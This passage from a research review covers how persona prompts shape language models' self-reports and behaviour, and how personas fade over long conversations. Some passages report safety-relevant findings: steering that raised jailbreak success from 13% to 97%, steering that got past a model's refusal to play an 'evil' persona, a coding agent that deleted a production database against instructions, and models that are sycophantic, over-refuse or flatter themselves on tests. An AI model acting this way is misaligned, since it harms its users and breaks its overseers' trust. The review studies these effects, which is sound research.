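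| Model and prompt | Food and biomedicine | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, demographics | 0.238 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B, backstory | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, demographics | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, backstory | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, demographics | 0.235 | 0.346 | 0.180 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, longer backstory | 0.147 | 0.218 | 0.139 |
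| Two random halves of the real participants | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

The 2024 results were modest. Backstories reduced the distance by 3% to 10% with Llama 3, but with Mixtral they did worse than a short biography on two of the three surveys. The paper highlights improvements of up to 18% and 27%, but those figures match its comparison between greedy and random matching of the same backstories. The 2026 results were much better, with reductions of 23% to 37%, though the simulated answers were still about twice as far from the real ones as one half of the participants' answers were from the other half's.

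### Longer and more consistent stories

The longer backstories come from a method in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025). It replaces the single request with an interview, using open-ended questions from an American oral history project. The base model answers each question with its earlier answers in context. The resulting stories average about 2,500 tokens, several times longer than before.

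A base model has more chances to make mistakes in a long text. A narrator who grew up in California may later claim to have always lived in another state, or the text may turn into website code. Kang and colleagues therefore had a chat model check every answer for contradictions and stray material, and the base model wrote a new answer whenever one failed. The chat model didn't judge the opinions in the stories, since that could have made the narrators more agreeable.

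They tested the stories on how American partisans see each other, where a model might give a stereotype of a Republican instead of a Republican's own view. In a Pew survey, Democrats rated their own party 1.63 points more favourably than Republicans rated it. The gap in Mixtral was 0.69 with demographic questions and answers, 0.71 with the older backstories and 1.26 with the longer ones. But in two Qwen models, the older backstories came closer than the longer ones to the human gap for Democrats.

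Kang and colleagues also varied one part of the method at a time with Mistral Small. The simulation improved as the pool grew from 2,500 to 41,000 stories and as the interviews went from one question to ten. The automatic consistency check reduced the distance from real answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

But detail doesn't always help. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, started with personas based only on census data and had models add increasing amounts of detail. When they simulated the 2024 US presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, the census-only personas came closest to the real result. With free-form descriptions, the Democrats won every state. The added details had made the personas more positive in tone and more progressive. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) also reports no systematic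 benefit from detailed personas when GPT judged designs. But *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that personality scores became more human as profiles gained realistic detail.

Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, attribute the election result to chat training. Chat models tend to invent pleasant people, whereas base models can also write as people who are bitter or unlucky. This explanation is plausible and fits the evasive life stories that chat models wrote for Anthology, but the 2026 experiments were about sharing money with supporters of either party, not voting, so they don't test it directly.

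### Reasons behind past opinions

An invented life story can match a person's demographics but get their opinions wrong. *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds* (Joshi, Ren and colleagues, 2025) starts from real answers instead. Its persona prompt contains a person's demographics and eight of their past judgments, such as "I am somewhat dissatisfied with my current job or career". A model then writes a plausible first-person reason for each judgment, which is also added to the prompt.

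The researchers could leave the kind of reason open or specify it. One version uses life experiences, so the dissatisfied worker might be an older man who loves social work but is tired of the paperwork. Others use the Big Five, Schwartz's values or "primal world beliefs", which are general beliefs about the world, such as whether it is safe or enticing.

The models had to predict how each of 750 Americans had answered ten further survey questions. Given demographics and judgments, GPT-4 was right 49.6% of the time. Adding reasons based on world beliefs raised this to 54.4%, while adding reasons of no particular kind raised it to 53.7%. Mistral 7B improved from 42.2% to 47.6% with reasons based on life experiences. Having GPT-4 reason step by step about the new question didn't help, so the benefit came from explaining the old answers.

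Predicting film ratings was harder. GPT-4's score fell from 34.8% to 24.8% with free-form reasons, but rose to 39.9% with reasons based on Schwartz's values. A free-form explanation of why someone liked one film can evidently mislead the model when it predicts their rating of the next.

Joshi and colleagues also asked 100 people to explain their own answers. On this smaller set of questions, GPT-4 scored 39.4% without reasons, 46.7% with the best generated reasons and 48.5% with people's own. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, although people's own reasons were a third as long. The generated reasons may be wrong about why a person holds an opinion, because they can improve predictions without being true.

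Unlike the personas in the election simulation, these became more accurate, even though they also contain a lot of model-written text. This is likely because every reason had to fit something the person had said, which left the model less room to invent a more agreeable character.

### What each method needs

| Method | Model access | Training | Added to the prompt | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
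| PICLe | Weights and token probabilities | Under a minute per persona, on a copy | Three short statements | Hundreds of statements about the trait |
| ICDPO | Probabilities for text the developer supplies | None | Two demonstrations | Several answers to every question |
| Backstories | A base model | None | Roughly 500 tokens in 2024, 2,500 or more later | Thousands of stories, and demographics to match |
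| Reasons for past judgments | Any capable chat model | None | Eight judgments with reasons, roughly 1,000 tokens | Real answers from the person |

A developer who can only send text to a commercial chat model can practically use either good examples of the trait or a user's past judgments along with the reasons for them. Backstories suit researchers who want a varied population, because a single story brings many traits with it and makes any one of them hard to control.

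## Whether a prompted trait changes behaviour

Superficial elicitation means that a prompted trait shows in questionnaire answers or style but doesn't carry over to other tasks. For example, an assistant with an agreeable persona might rate itself as considerate and write warm replies, but give in to users' opinions no more often than it did without the persona. This is enough for a developer who only wants a warmer tone, but not for a social scientist who wants to know how agreeable people would act in an experiment.

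Detecting superficial elicitation requires a behavioural task, which measures what a model chooses rather than how it describes itself. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave the same models questionnaires and behavioural tasks, first without personas and then with them.

### Default traits before and after chat training

Han and colleagues compared six small base models with the same models after they were trained to follow instructions, to see how this training shapes a model's default traits. All the models took the BFI and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. Each model answered every item 27 times, with small changes to the sampling settings and a neutral system prompt.

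The trained versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, while extraversion and conscientiousness didn't differ reliably. Openness separated the two groups best. With the other scores equal, an openness score one standard deviation higher raised the odds that the answers came from a trained version about 4.4 times. (The paper describes this as a gap of 1.5 standard deviations, but the number is a logistic regression coefficient, which measures odds.)

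Training also made the answers more consistent from run to run on every trait except agreeableness, and it made the traits correlate more as they do in people. In the trained models, self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and agreeableness and fell with neuroticism. In the base models, the first two links were weaker and the third was absent.

Larger commercial models have even more orderly profiles. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposites, such as "orderly" and "chaotic", and compared the profiles with people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The commercial models mostly had the profiles of competent, kind helpers, and GPT-5.0's closest matches included Data, the android from *Star Trek*. The profile of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, was close to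 Macbeth's.

To measure coherence, the researchers predicted each of a model's ratings from its other 463, based on how traits go together in the characters. The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.76 or more for the 12 models they classed as closed, and below 0.5 for the 10 open ones. Instruction training doesn't guarantee a coherent self-description, since OLMo 2 7B Instruct, an open model, reached only 0.10.

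### Four behavioural tasks

Han and colleagues tested 12 instruction-trained models, from Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four behavioural tasks they adapted from psychology. The last column of the table lists traits associated with more of each behaviour in people, according to the research they reviewed.

| Task | What the model does | Behaviour measured | Traits that go with it in people |
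|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | Chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards add points, but a bad one costs points and ends the game. | Risk-taking: more cards | Extraversion, openness |
| Implicit bias | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups, such as Black or White | Stereotyped pairings | Extraversion, neuroticism |
| Honesty | Answers a factual question and rates its confidence, then sees the answer again and gives a second rating | Overconfidence, and inconsistency between the ratings | Neuroticism (both), extraversion (overconfidence) |
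| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma with yes or no, then answers again after the user takes the opposite side | Switching to the user's side | Agreeableness, extraversion, neuroticism |

About 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. That is far more than chance alone would produce, so the self-reports were at least somewhat related to behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

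The results were mixed, for example on sycophancy. Higher openness scores were associated with less switching to the user's side, as in people. Higher neuroticism scores were also associated with less switching, whereas anxious people tend to conform more. Agreeable answers were associated with more switching in the large models and less in the small ones.

The largest models came closer to the human pattern. Counting all links, significant or not, 64% went in the same direction as in humans for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, though only Qwen3-235B's figure was clearly better than chance.

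### What an agreeable persona changed

Han and colleagues then tested whether giving a model a persona would make its behaviour match that persona. One of their prompts was "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." They also tried two other phrasings from earlier research and varied the adjectives. A second persona, for self-regulation, used words such as "disciplined" and "goal-oriented". They measured the agreeable persona's effect on sycophancy and the disciplined persona's effect on risk-taking.

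Their analysis worked backwards, by trying to tell from a model's scores whether the persona had been in the prompt:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta z + \dots$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the persona was present, $z$ is a score in standard deviations, $\alpha$ is a constant, and the dots stand for other scores and control variables. If $\beta$ is zero, the score does not help predict whether the persona was present.

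A self-reported agreeableness score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 ($\beta = 3.95$, $e^{3.95} \approx 52$). Sycophantic behaviour did not reliably predict the persona ($\beta = 0.03$, p = 0.67), and the same increase multiplied the odds by only 1.03. The disciplined persona likewise raised self-reported self-regulation but had no reliable effect on the number of cards.

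Even on the questionnaires, the disciplined persona unexpectedly lowered agreeableness and openness, although both had been associated with higher self-regulation in the trained models without a persona.

This is good evidence of superficial elicitation, but it has gaps. The persona's effect on sycophancy ($\beta$) ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across the three phrasings. At least one of these effects was highly significant, though small compared with the effect on the questionnaire. The analysis also pooled all 12 models. Agreeableness and sycophancy were linked in opposite directions in large and small models, so the persona could have had opposite effects that cancelled out.

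The card game is also a doubtful test of discipline. The model is told to maximise its points, and a disciplined player would do that by working out the best number of cards, which isn't necessarily low. The experiment also uses only two personas, so it doesn't show whether value prompts or optimised self-reflections carry over further.

### Specific intentions instead of broad traits

A more basic objection is that broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too. The correlation between a trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20, so the trait usually accounts for at most 4% of the variation in the behaviour (0.20² = 0.04). An agreeable person doesn't give way in every argument, so it may be unfair to expect a model prompted to be agreeable to do so.

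Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, took up this objection. The team consists of the researchers behind *The Personality Illusion* and one new member. They compared the Big Five with the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to explain specific acts. According to this theory, a person's intention to do something depends on three things:

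- Attitude: whether they think well of doing it.
- Subjective norm: whether they feel that others expect it of them.
- Perceived behavioural control: whether they feel able to do it.

Intention then predicts the act. The questions are about a specific act in a specific situation, so for the card game they cover turning over cards carefully in this game rather than being a cautious person. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

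The researchers gave 11 models the same four kinds of task. Before each task, they gave the model a questionnaire about one of two policies for approaching it. For sycophancy, the policies were to rely on one's own judgement or to defer when uncertain, and for the card game, to avoid losses or to seek gains. The questionnaire didn't tell the model to follow the policy or mention the upcoming task.

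For each model, the researchers correlated how strongly it endorsed a policy with how closely its behaviour matched that policy, across 54 runs with different settings. The table gives the average correlations over the models. The Big Five column gives the result for whichever of the two traits chosen for each task did better.

| Task | Big Five, same conversation | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
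|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (attitude) | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy (intention) | 0.06 | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Card game (intention) | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Implicit bias (intention) | −0.03 | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

Within one conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. The average correlation was 0.40 across the three volitional tasks, in which people can choose what to do. This excludes the implicit bias test, which is designed to catch automatic associations. The Big Five did not reliably predict behaviour. Only three of 88 combinations of model, task and trait gave a significant correlation, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

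Scores varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.75 across all the specific measures, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.53, so its behaviour tended to contradict what it had just endorsed.

### When the questionnaire is out of sight

When a model completes a questionnaire and a task in the same conversation, its questionnaire answers are still in the prompt when the task begins. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the two into separate conversations, the link between questionnaire answers and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a reliably positive link across all the tasks.

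The models almost never switched to the user's side after questions about relying on their own judgement. They switched 43% of the time after questions about deferring when uncertain, and 55% of the time with no questionnaire in the conversation. The questions had evidently worked as a hint about how to behave.

A further check supports this reading. The researchers compared pairs of conversations that differed only in the policy. A larger gap in endorsement went with a larger gap in behaviour in the card game (0.46) but not for sycophancy (−0.02). How often a model switched therefore depended only on which policy the questions had mentioned, not on how strongly the model endorsed independence.

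Even the BFI, which mentions no policy, changed the models' later behaviour. With it in the conversation, they switched sides only 17% of the time and turned over an average of 13.2 cards instead of 8.9. Anyone who checks a persona with a questionnaire should therefore run the behavioural task in a fresh conversation.

The negative correlation for implicit bias means that the models followed a policy less the more they endorsed it. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and end up showing more of it. A simpler explanation is that the models probably endorsed unbiased sorting more strongly than quick, intuitive sorting, but made much the same stereotyped pairings after either questionnaire. Their behaviour then matched the policy they endorsed less, which is enough to make the correlation negative.

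The last column of the table gives the results with personas added. The researchers used 30 short character descriptions, such as "A former Olympic discus thrower" and "A bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians". Personas did not restore the link between answers and behaviour in any of the nine models that lacked it, and they weakened it in the two that had it. The researchers tested personas because a stable character might have kept answers and behaviour consistent across conversations.

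Personas made the models' self-reports more consistent. The correlation between a model's openness scores in two matching conversations was 0.01 without personas and 0.61 with them. A persona can therefore give a model a recognisable and repeatable self-description that still doesn't predict its choices.

### How far this answers the objection

The second experiment shows that the choice of questionnaire matters. A model's answers can predict its behaviour about as well as people's answers predict theirs, at least within one conversation. The weak results for broad traits therefore don't prove that self-reports are always uninformative.

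Kocielnik and colleagues' specific questions mentioned both the task and a policy, while the Big Five items mentioned neither. They made the comparison unequal on purpose, because Ajzen's theory centres on a close fit between the question and the behaviour. But a question that names a policy can also work as a hint. Because the design can't fully separate a better measurement from a stronger suggestion, it doesn't show that specificity made the difference.

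Without personas, Big Five scores also had little chance of predicting behaviour because they were mostly noise, as the 0.01 for openness shows. The researchers looked for links within each model, across runs that differed only in sampling settings and neutral system prompts, whereas studies of people compare individuals whose personalities differ. Once personas made openness scores repeatable, the correlation between openness and risk-taking in the same conversation rose from 0.06 to 0.21, about the level found in people. The rise could still be due to chance, and the other Big Five links stayed near zero.

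The experiment also doesn't repeat the test of the agreeable persona. A discus thrower isn't particularly likely to defer to others, so testing such characters doesn't show whether prompting for a specific trait changes the behaviour that goes with it.

The objection is also weaker against that persona test than against the links between default traits and behaviour. If a persona raises agreeableness by two standard deviations, and agreeableness and sycophancy correlate at 0.2, sycophancy should rise by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations. Hundreds of runs should be enough to detect even this modest effect. The calculation assumes that a prompted change works like a difference between two people, which nobody has established. Still, weak links in people don't explain why such a large change in self-reports had almost no effect on behaviour.

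### Turning questionnaire items into advice

Another way to make the test fairer is to build each task from the questionnaire item itself. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) did this for empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They reworded each item as a tendency in giving advice. For example, an item about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset with them became a tendency to recommend doing so. They then had a model write realistic dilemmas with two options, one that fits the item and one that goes against it. Three people checked each dilemma, and 2,262 remained.

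Twenty-five models advised a user in these dilemmas, with instructions to commit to one option. Another model identified which option each reply recommended, and a manual check of 100 cases found no errors. The self-reports predicted the advice poorly. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting but recommended the impulsive option. Each dilemma came from a specific item, so the vagueness of broad traits can't explain the mismatch.

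In the study, a model typically recommended the same option in more than 90% of its replies to a dilemma, even when people were evenly split on it. The study didn't use personas, but this result suggests why they may not easily change a model's decisions, because a persona would have to overcome that default before the advice changed.

### What users and raters notice

People can easily notice a chatbot's assigned personality when they talk to it. In a preliminary study for *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), participants rated an agreeable chatbot at 5.00 for agreeableness and a non-agreeable one at 2.38, on a questionnaire that normally runs from 1 to 7. They also found the agreeable chatbot more conscientious, emotionally stable and intelligent. Either the personality setting affected more than agreeableness, or the chatbot's pleasant manner improved participants' opinion of its other traits.

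The personality users perceive in conversation with a chatbot may still differ from the one its questionnaire answers suggest. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a study by Huiqi Zou and colleagues that found such a difference.

One possible reason is that questionnaires for people ask about the wrong things. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 items about habits that vary between chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis of the answers produced five traits:

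- Responsiveness: adapts to the user and engages with the request.
- Deference: stays within the request and withholds judgement.
- Guardedness: is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests.
- Boldness: is original, confident and opinionated.
- Verbosity: adds preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help.

The models also responded to 20 ordinary user requests, five times each. Three language models rated all 2,500 responses on the same five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

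The two sets of ratings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.51 across the traits. The models' self-reports hardly matched the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be chance. Self-reported verbosity also barely correlated with the number of words in the responses (0.12).

The failure on guardedness is the most informative, because the human ratings were most reliable for this trait. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as far more guarded. Across all the models, the correlation between self-ratings and human ratings was −0.14, so the gap between them doesn't come only from using human traits. However, Contreras tested models without personas and so measured their default habits.

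For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference was just significant (p = 0.04), without a correction for testing several traits. If it holds up, a study that checks a model's self-reports only against another model's ratings could find much closer agreement than it would with human ratings.

### Failures outside the laboratory

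Prama and colleagues also compared the models' flattering self-ratings with failures in use. Nearly all the models rated themselves as knowledgeable and competent, but lawyers have submitted court documents citing cases that chatbots made up. Most models also leaned towards "careful", but in April 2026 the founder of PocketOS reported that a coding agent running on Claude had deleted the company's production database in nine seconds, despite an instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

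These cases show that a model's description of itself doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, but they don't measure how far the two differ. Prama and colleagues didn't count how often each model fails, and some of the incidents involved different models from the ones that took the questionnaire. A generally careful agent can also make one disastrous mistake. To find out whether models that rate themselves as careful make fewer such mistakes, researchers would have to give the same models both the questionnaire and many risky tasks.

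## Why some traits resist prompting and others fade

Prompting can fail even when the task stays the same. Some traits appear only weakly despite a full description in the prompt, and others fade as the conversation goes on. In both cases, the model tends to fall back on its default character, the calm and helpful assistant that chat training produces.

### Traits that are hard to prompt

In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) looked for such traits with a test called TRAIT. It covers the Big Five and the Dark Triad, three socially harmful traits: Machiavellianism (cynical and manipulative), narcissism (grandiose and entitled) and psychopathy (impulsive, with little empathy or anxiety). The model reads about a situation and picks one of four answers, rather than rating itself.

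The researchers built the test with GPT-4:

1. They started with 71 items from two questionnaires for people, such as being outgoing and sociable.
2. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions, for instance preferring sociable hobbies to solitary ones.
3. For each description, GPT-4 picked five fitting situations from a large database of everyday events and wrote a question about each. In one, a user walks to clear their mind, but inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful.
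4. GPT-4 added four answers, two for a high scorer and two for a low scorer. One answer keeps the walks sociable, for example, while another recommends walking alone.

The TRAIT test has 8,000 questions. Two psychology experts judged whether the answers to 200 of them showed a high or low level of the trait, and were right 97.5% of the time. When eight models could answer in their own words, they refused 54% of the items on the Big Five Inventory (BFI) but only 3% of TRAIT's questions. Swapping the order of the options still changed about a third of their answers on TRAIT, so a single answer means little, but the test averages the answers to a thousand questions for each trait.

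Lee and colleagues then gave four models persona prompts in three styles from earlier studies, with an explanation of the trait. The table shows how well the answers fitted the prompt, with 100 as a perfect fit.

| Prompted trait | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High psychopathy | 72 | 99 | 76 | 72 |
| High neuroticism | 86 | 85 | 62 | 58 |
| Low conscientiousness | 94 | 69 | 66 | 53 |
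| High conscientiousness | 99 | 98 | 94 | 81 |

Prompts for a high level of a trait scored 85.6 on average, but only 79.8 for psychopathy and about 72 for neuroticism. Prompts for low conscientiousness scored lower still, at about 71. However, results varied widely between models. GPT-3.5 simulated high psychopathy almost perfectly, and GPT-4 had little trouble with low conscientiousness.

The scores also don't show how much each prompt changed GPT-4's responses. Without a persona, GPT-4 scored 0 for psychopathy and 93 for conscientiousness. The psychopathic prompt therefore raised its psychopathy score by 72 points, though not to the maximum, while the conscientious prompt raised its conscientiousness score by only 6.

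Lee and colleagues suspect that alignment training is responsible, because psychopathy may be the dark trait closest to the harms that developers train models to avoid. In one model family, instruction training alone cut the default psychopathy score by 50 points. But safety can't be the whole explanation, because the same prompts raised Machiavellianism and narcissism, which are also undesirable, to 87 and 85, and worked less well on neuroticism, which is mostly harmless. Developers also reward calm and thorough answers, so training for quality may counteract prompts for anxious or careless advice.

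Even when such a prompt works, it can also induce other traits. GPT-3.5 scored 81 for psychopathy when prompted only to be disagreeable. Low agreeableness and psychopathy are also correlated in people, but less strongly.

The newer open model gpt-oss-20b gives a clearer example of safety training. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to collect "evil" replies from it by putting the trait in its system prompt, but the model refused to write any. They then used activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal activity while it runs. They took a direction for "evil" from a fine-tuned version of the model and added it to the original, which then expressed the trait, though its written reasoning still contained refusals. The original model could therefore produce the behaviour, but its training had blocked the usual way of prompting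 it. Another open model, Qwen3-8B, showed no such resistance on any of the 19 general traits they tested, including evil.

Prompts can also have trouble with unusual combinations of views. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal for fear of harming the power grid. The researchers gave three small open models the backgrounds of real survey participants and asked them to predict each person's answers. The models were right 27% to 29% of the time with a prompt, and 38% to 41% after training that gave each persona its own internal representation. On politics, all three scored 13.8% with the prompt, probably because they gave everyone the same stock answers. But the training used other people's answers, apparently to the same dozen questions per topic, so some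 of the improvement may come from learning which answers are common.

### Flattering answers to personality tests

People tend to make themselves look good on questionnaires, which psychologists call social desirability bias. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), by Salecha and colleagues, found the same bias in many language models. The researchers varied how many items of a 100-item Big Five questionnaire a model saw at once, because a long list is more obviously a personality test than a single item. The models gave more flattering answers when there were enough items to show that it was a test, and shuffling or rewording the questions didn't remove the effect.

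According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), this bias raises extraversion scores and lowers neuroticism scores. It also keeps models from claiming less respectable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly, though these values appear in their answers to indirect questions.

The bias persists when models are given a persona. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine models invented personas with known trait levels. On an ordinary rating scale, the models' answers shifted strongly in the flattering direction. They therefore built a questionnaire of 30 pairs of statements, in which the two statements in each pair describe different traits but are equally flattering. For example, a model might have to say which describes it better, keeping its desk tidy or making friends easily. Since neither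 answer looks better, the choice depends more on the persona. This format greatly reduced the bias and still recovered most of the intended profiles.

A model prompted to be neurotic may still score low on neuroticism, either because the prompt failed to make it anxious or because it played an anxious character but answered the test too favourably. TRAIT reduces this ambiguity by not asking for self-ratings, but its answer options can still differ in how sensible they sound as advice.

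### How a persona fades

A persona prompt usually comes at the start of a conversation and has to keep working as the conversation grows. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test of whether it does. Two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. The researchers then go back to each round and replace the partner's message with a fixed question, such as what tourists do in London. A short program checks whether the new reply follows the system prompt, in this case by detecting its language. The question isn't added to the conversation, so it can't influence later rounds.

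In 200 such conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own prompt less and less. It also picked up its partner's manner of speaking, and so began to follow the partner's prompt, which it had never seen. But only one of the five kinds of prompt tested described a character, so the results are more about instructions in general than about personality.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested personality directly in seven newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models played eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. In half of the conversations, an interviewer asked about the character's life and tastes. In the other half, a user asked for help with tasks such as planning a trip to Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and gave the model the text up to each cut, followed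 by a set of test questions that included an interview based on the BFI.

As conversations grew longer, the models' BFI scores moved away from the character's and toward those of the same model without a persona. The word patterns that set the characters' replies apart from ordinary ones were also 41% less frequent at the end than at the start. The personas faded faster in the task conversations. They faded less in larger models, but still faded in the largest. All the conversations fitted within the models' context windows, so the persona prompt was always available.

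With this kind of fading, an AI tutor that is supposed to ask guiding questions could slowly start giving away the answers. But fading can also make a model safer. At the start of an interview, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but it refused after 102 rounds.

Few users will see the full effect, since these conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. The user's messages also came from a fixed list. A real user who enjoyed talking to a vampire would probably respond to the character and might help keep it going.

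*SPASM* (2026) measures drift without a description of how the character should answer. It repeats questions such as "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" at set points in a conversation. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), and the drift at turn $t$ is the distance from the first answer:

$$\text{Drift}_t = d_{\cos}\big(\text{emb}(r_t), \text{emb}(r_0)\big)$$

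Here $r_0$ is the first answer, $r_t$ is the answer at turn $t$, and $d_{\cos}$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction. This measure works for any persona, but it measures only how much the answers change, so a character who reacts sensibly to bad news during the conversation would also score as drifting.

The default assistant character can drift as well. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three models over conversations of up to 15 turns. The models moved furthest from their usual assistant state in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and only slightly in coding and writing. This fits with Lestat and HAL fading faster during tasks, since practical requests seem to move a model towards the assistant character whatever role it started in.

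But even coding doesn't keep the assistant character stable indefinitely. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations on very long coding sessions and found drift across model families, mainly in how the models described themselves and in their tone. Some changed almost immediately, others after dozens of steps, and one hardly at all. Coding agents often replace old text with a summary to save space, but across 169 cases this didn't reliably restore the original character. Most of the models continued sessions written by another model, so the study doesn't show how much they would drift in their own.

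### Why the early prompt loses influence

The leading explanation for fading is that the model pays less attention to the persona prompt over time. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. For every new token, each of its many attention heads gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1. Li and colleagues added up the weights on the system prompt:

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i \in \text{prompt}} \alpha_{t,i}$$

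Here $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the attention weight on token $i$ when the model has read $t$ tokens. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of it after 1,000 tokens and 1% after 10,000. In the Llama 2 7B attention head that the researchers plotted, the prompt's share instead stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Text from the other speaker thus seems to reduce attention to the prompt more than the model's own text does.

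The researchers then raised the prompt's share from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. For $k = 0.5$, a share of 0.09 becomes 0.3. With this change, Llama 2 70B followed its prompts better but did worse on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages had similar effects on both. It helped more in later turns, but took up space in the conversation.

This experiment shows that extra attention can strengthen a prompt, but not that falling attention weakened it. Li and colleagues call that explanation a hypothesis. The difference between interviews and task conversations suggests that attention to the early prompt isn't the only cause. Luz de Araujo and colleagues still found that difference after accounting for text length, so the content must matter too. In an interview, every reply in character is further evidence of who is speaking, whereas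 in a conversation about recipes the replies increasingly read like an ordinary assistant's, and the model continues in that style.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) lists two other possible causes. Models may lack a way to give an instruction more weight as competing text builds up. They may also be sycophantic, giving agreeable replies that the conversation seems to call for rather than replies that suit the character.

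### What a prompt changes inside the model

Prompted and unprompted values partly overlap inside a model, as *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* found, and steering shows how strong each part is. For each kind, Han and colleagues subtracted the model's average activity in replies that didn't express a value from its average in replies that did:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{expressed}} - \bar{a}_{\text{not expressed}}$$

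This gave a prompted and an unprompted direction for every value. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering with the prompted direction raised PVQ scores by 2.44 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.86 for the unprompted one. When the researchers removed from each direction what it shared with the other, the prompted one still raised scores by 1.31 points, but the unprompted one raised them by only 0.23.

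The part that the prompted and unprompted directions share seems to encode the value's meaning. Across the ten values, the shared parts roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle, while the differences between prompted and unprompted directions did not.

Prompting a model to express a value also makes it more obedient, and this extra obedience is similar for every value. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards this obedience raised the success rate of jailbreak prompts from 13% to 97% on one set of harmful requests. The same kind of steering helped models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translations, but hardly helped with strict formatting, apparently because the models lacked the skill for it.

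Wording was also less varied when the researchers steered with the prompted part alone. For example, replies about achievement kept returning to words like "excellence" and "goal". Individual units in the network showed a similar difference, with those specific to prompted security responding to words such as "warning" and "threat", and those specific to unprompted achievement responding to personal projects and setbacks, even when the text didn't mention achievement. If prompted traits depend more on explicit keywords, they may be less likely to show in tasks that never name the trait. That would help explain superficial elicitation, but the study didn't test this link.

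### Comparisons with steering and fine-tuning

Comparing prompts with other ways of changing a model shows which limits are specific to prompting. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared prompts with activation steering on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts were simple descriptions of the form "You are ...". A GPT-4.1 judge scored how well the replies showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100.

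| Behaviour | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|
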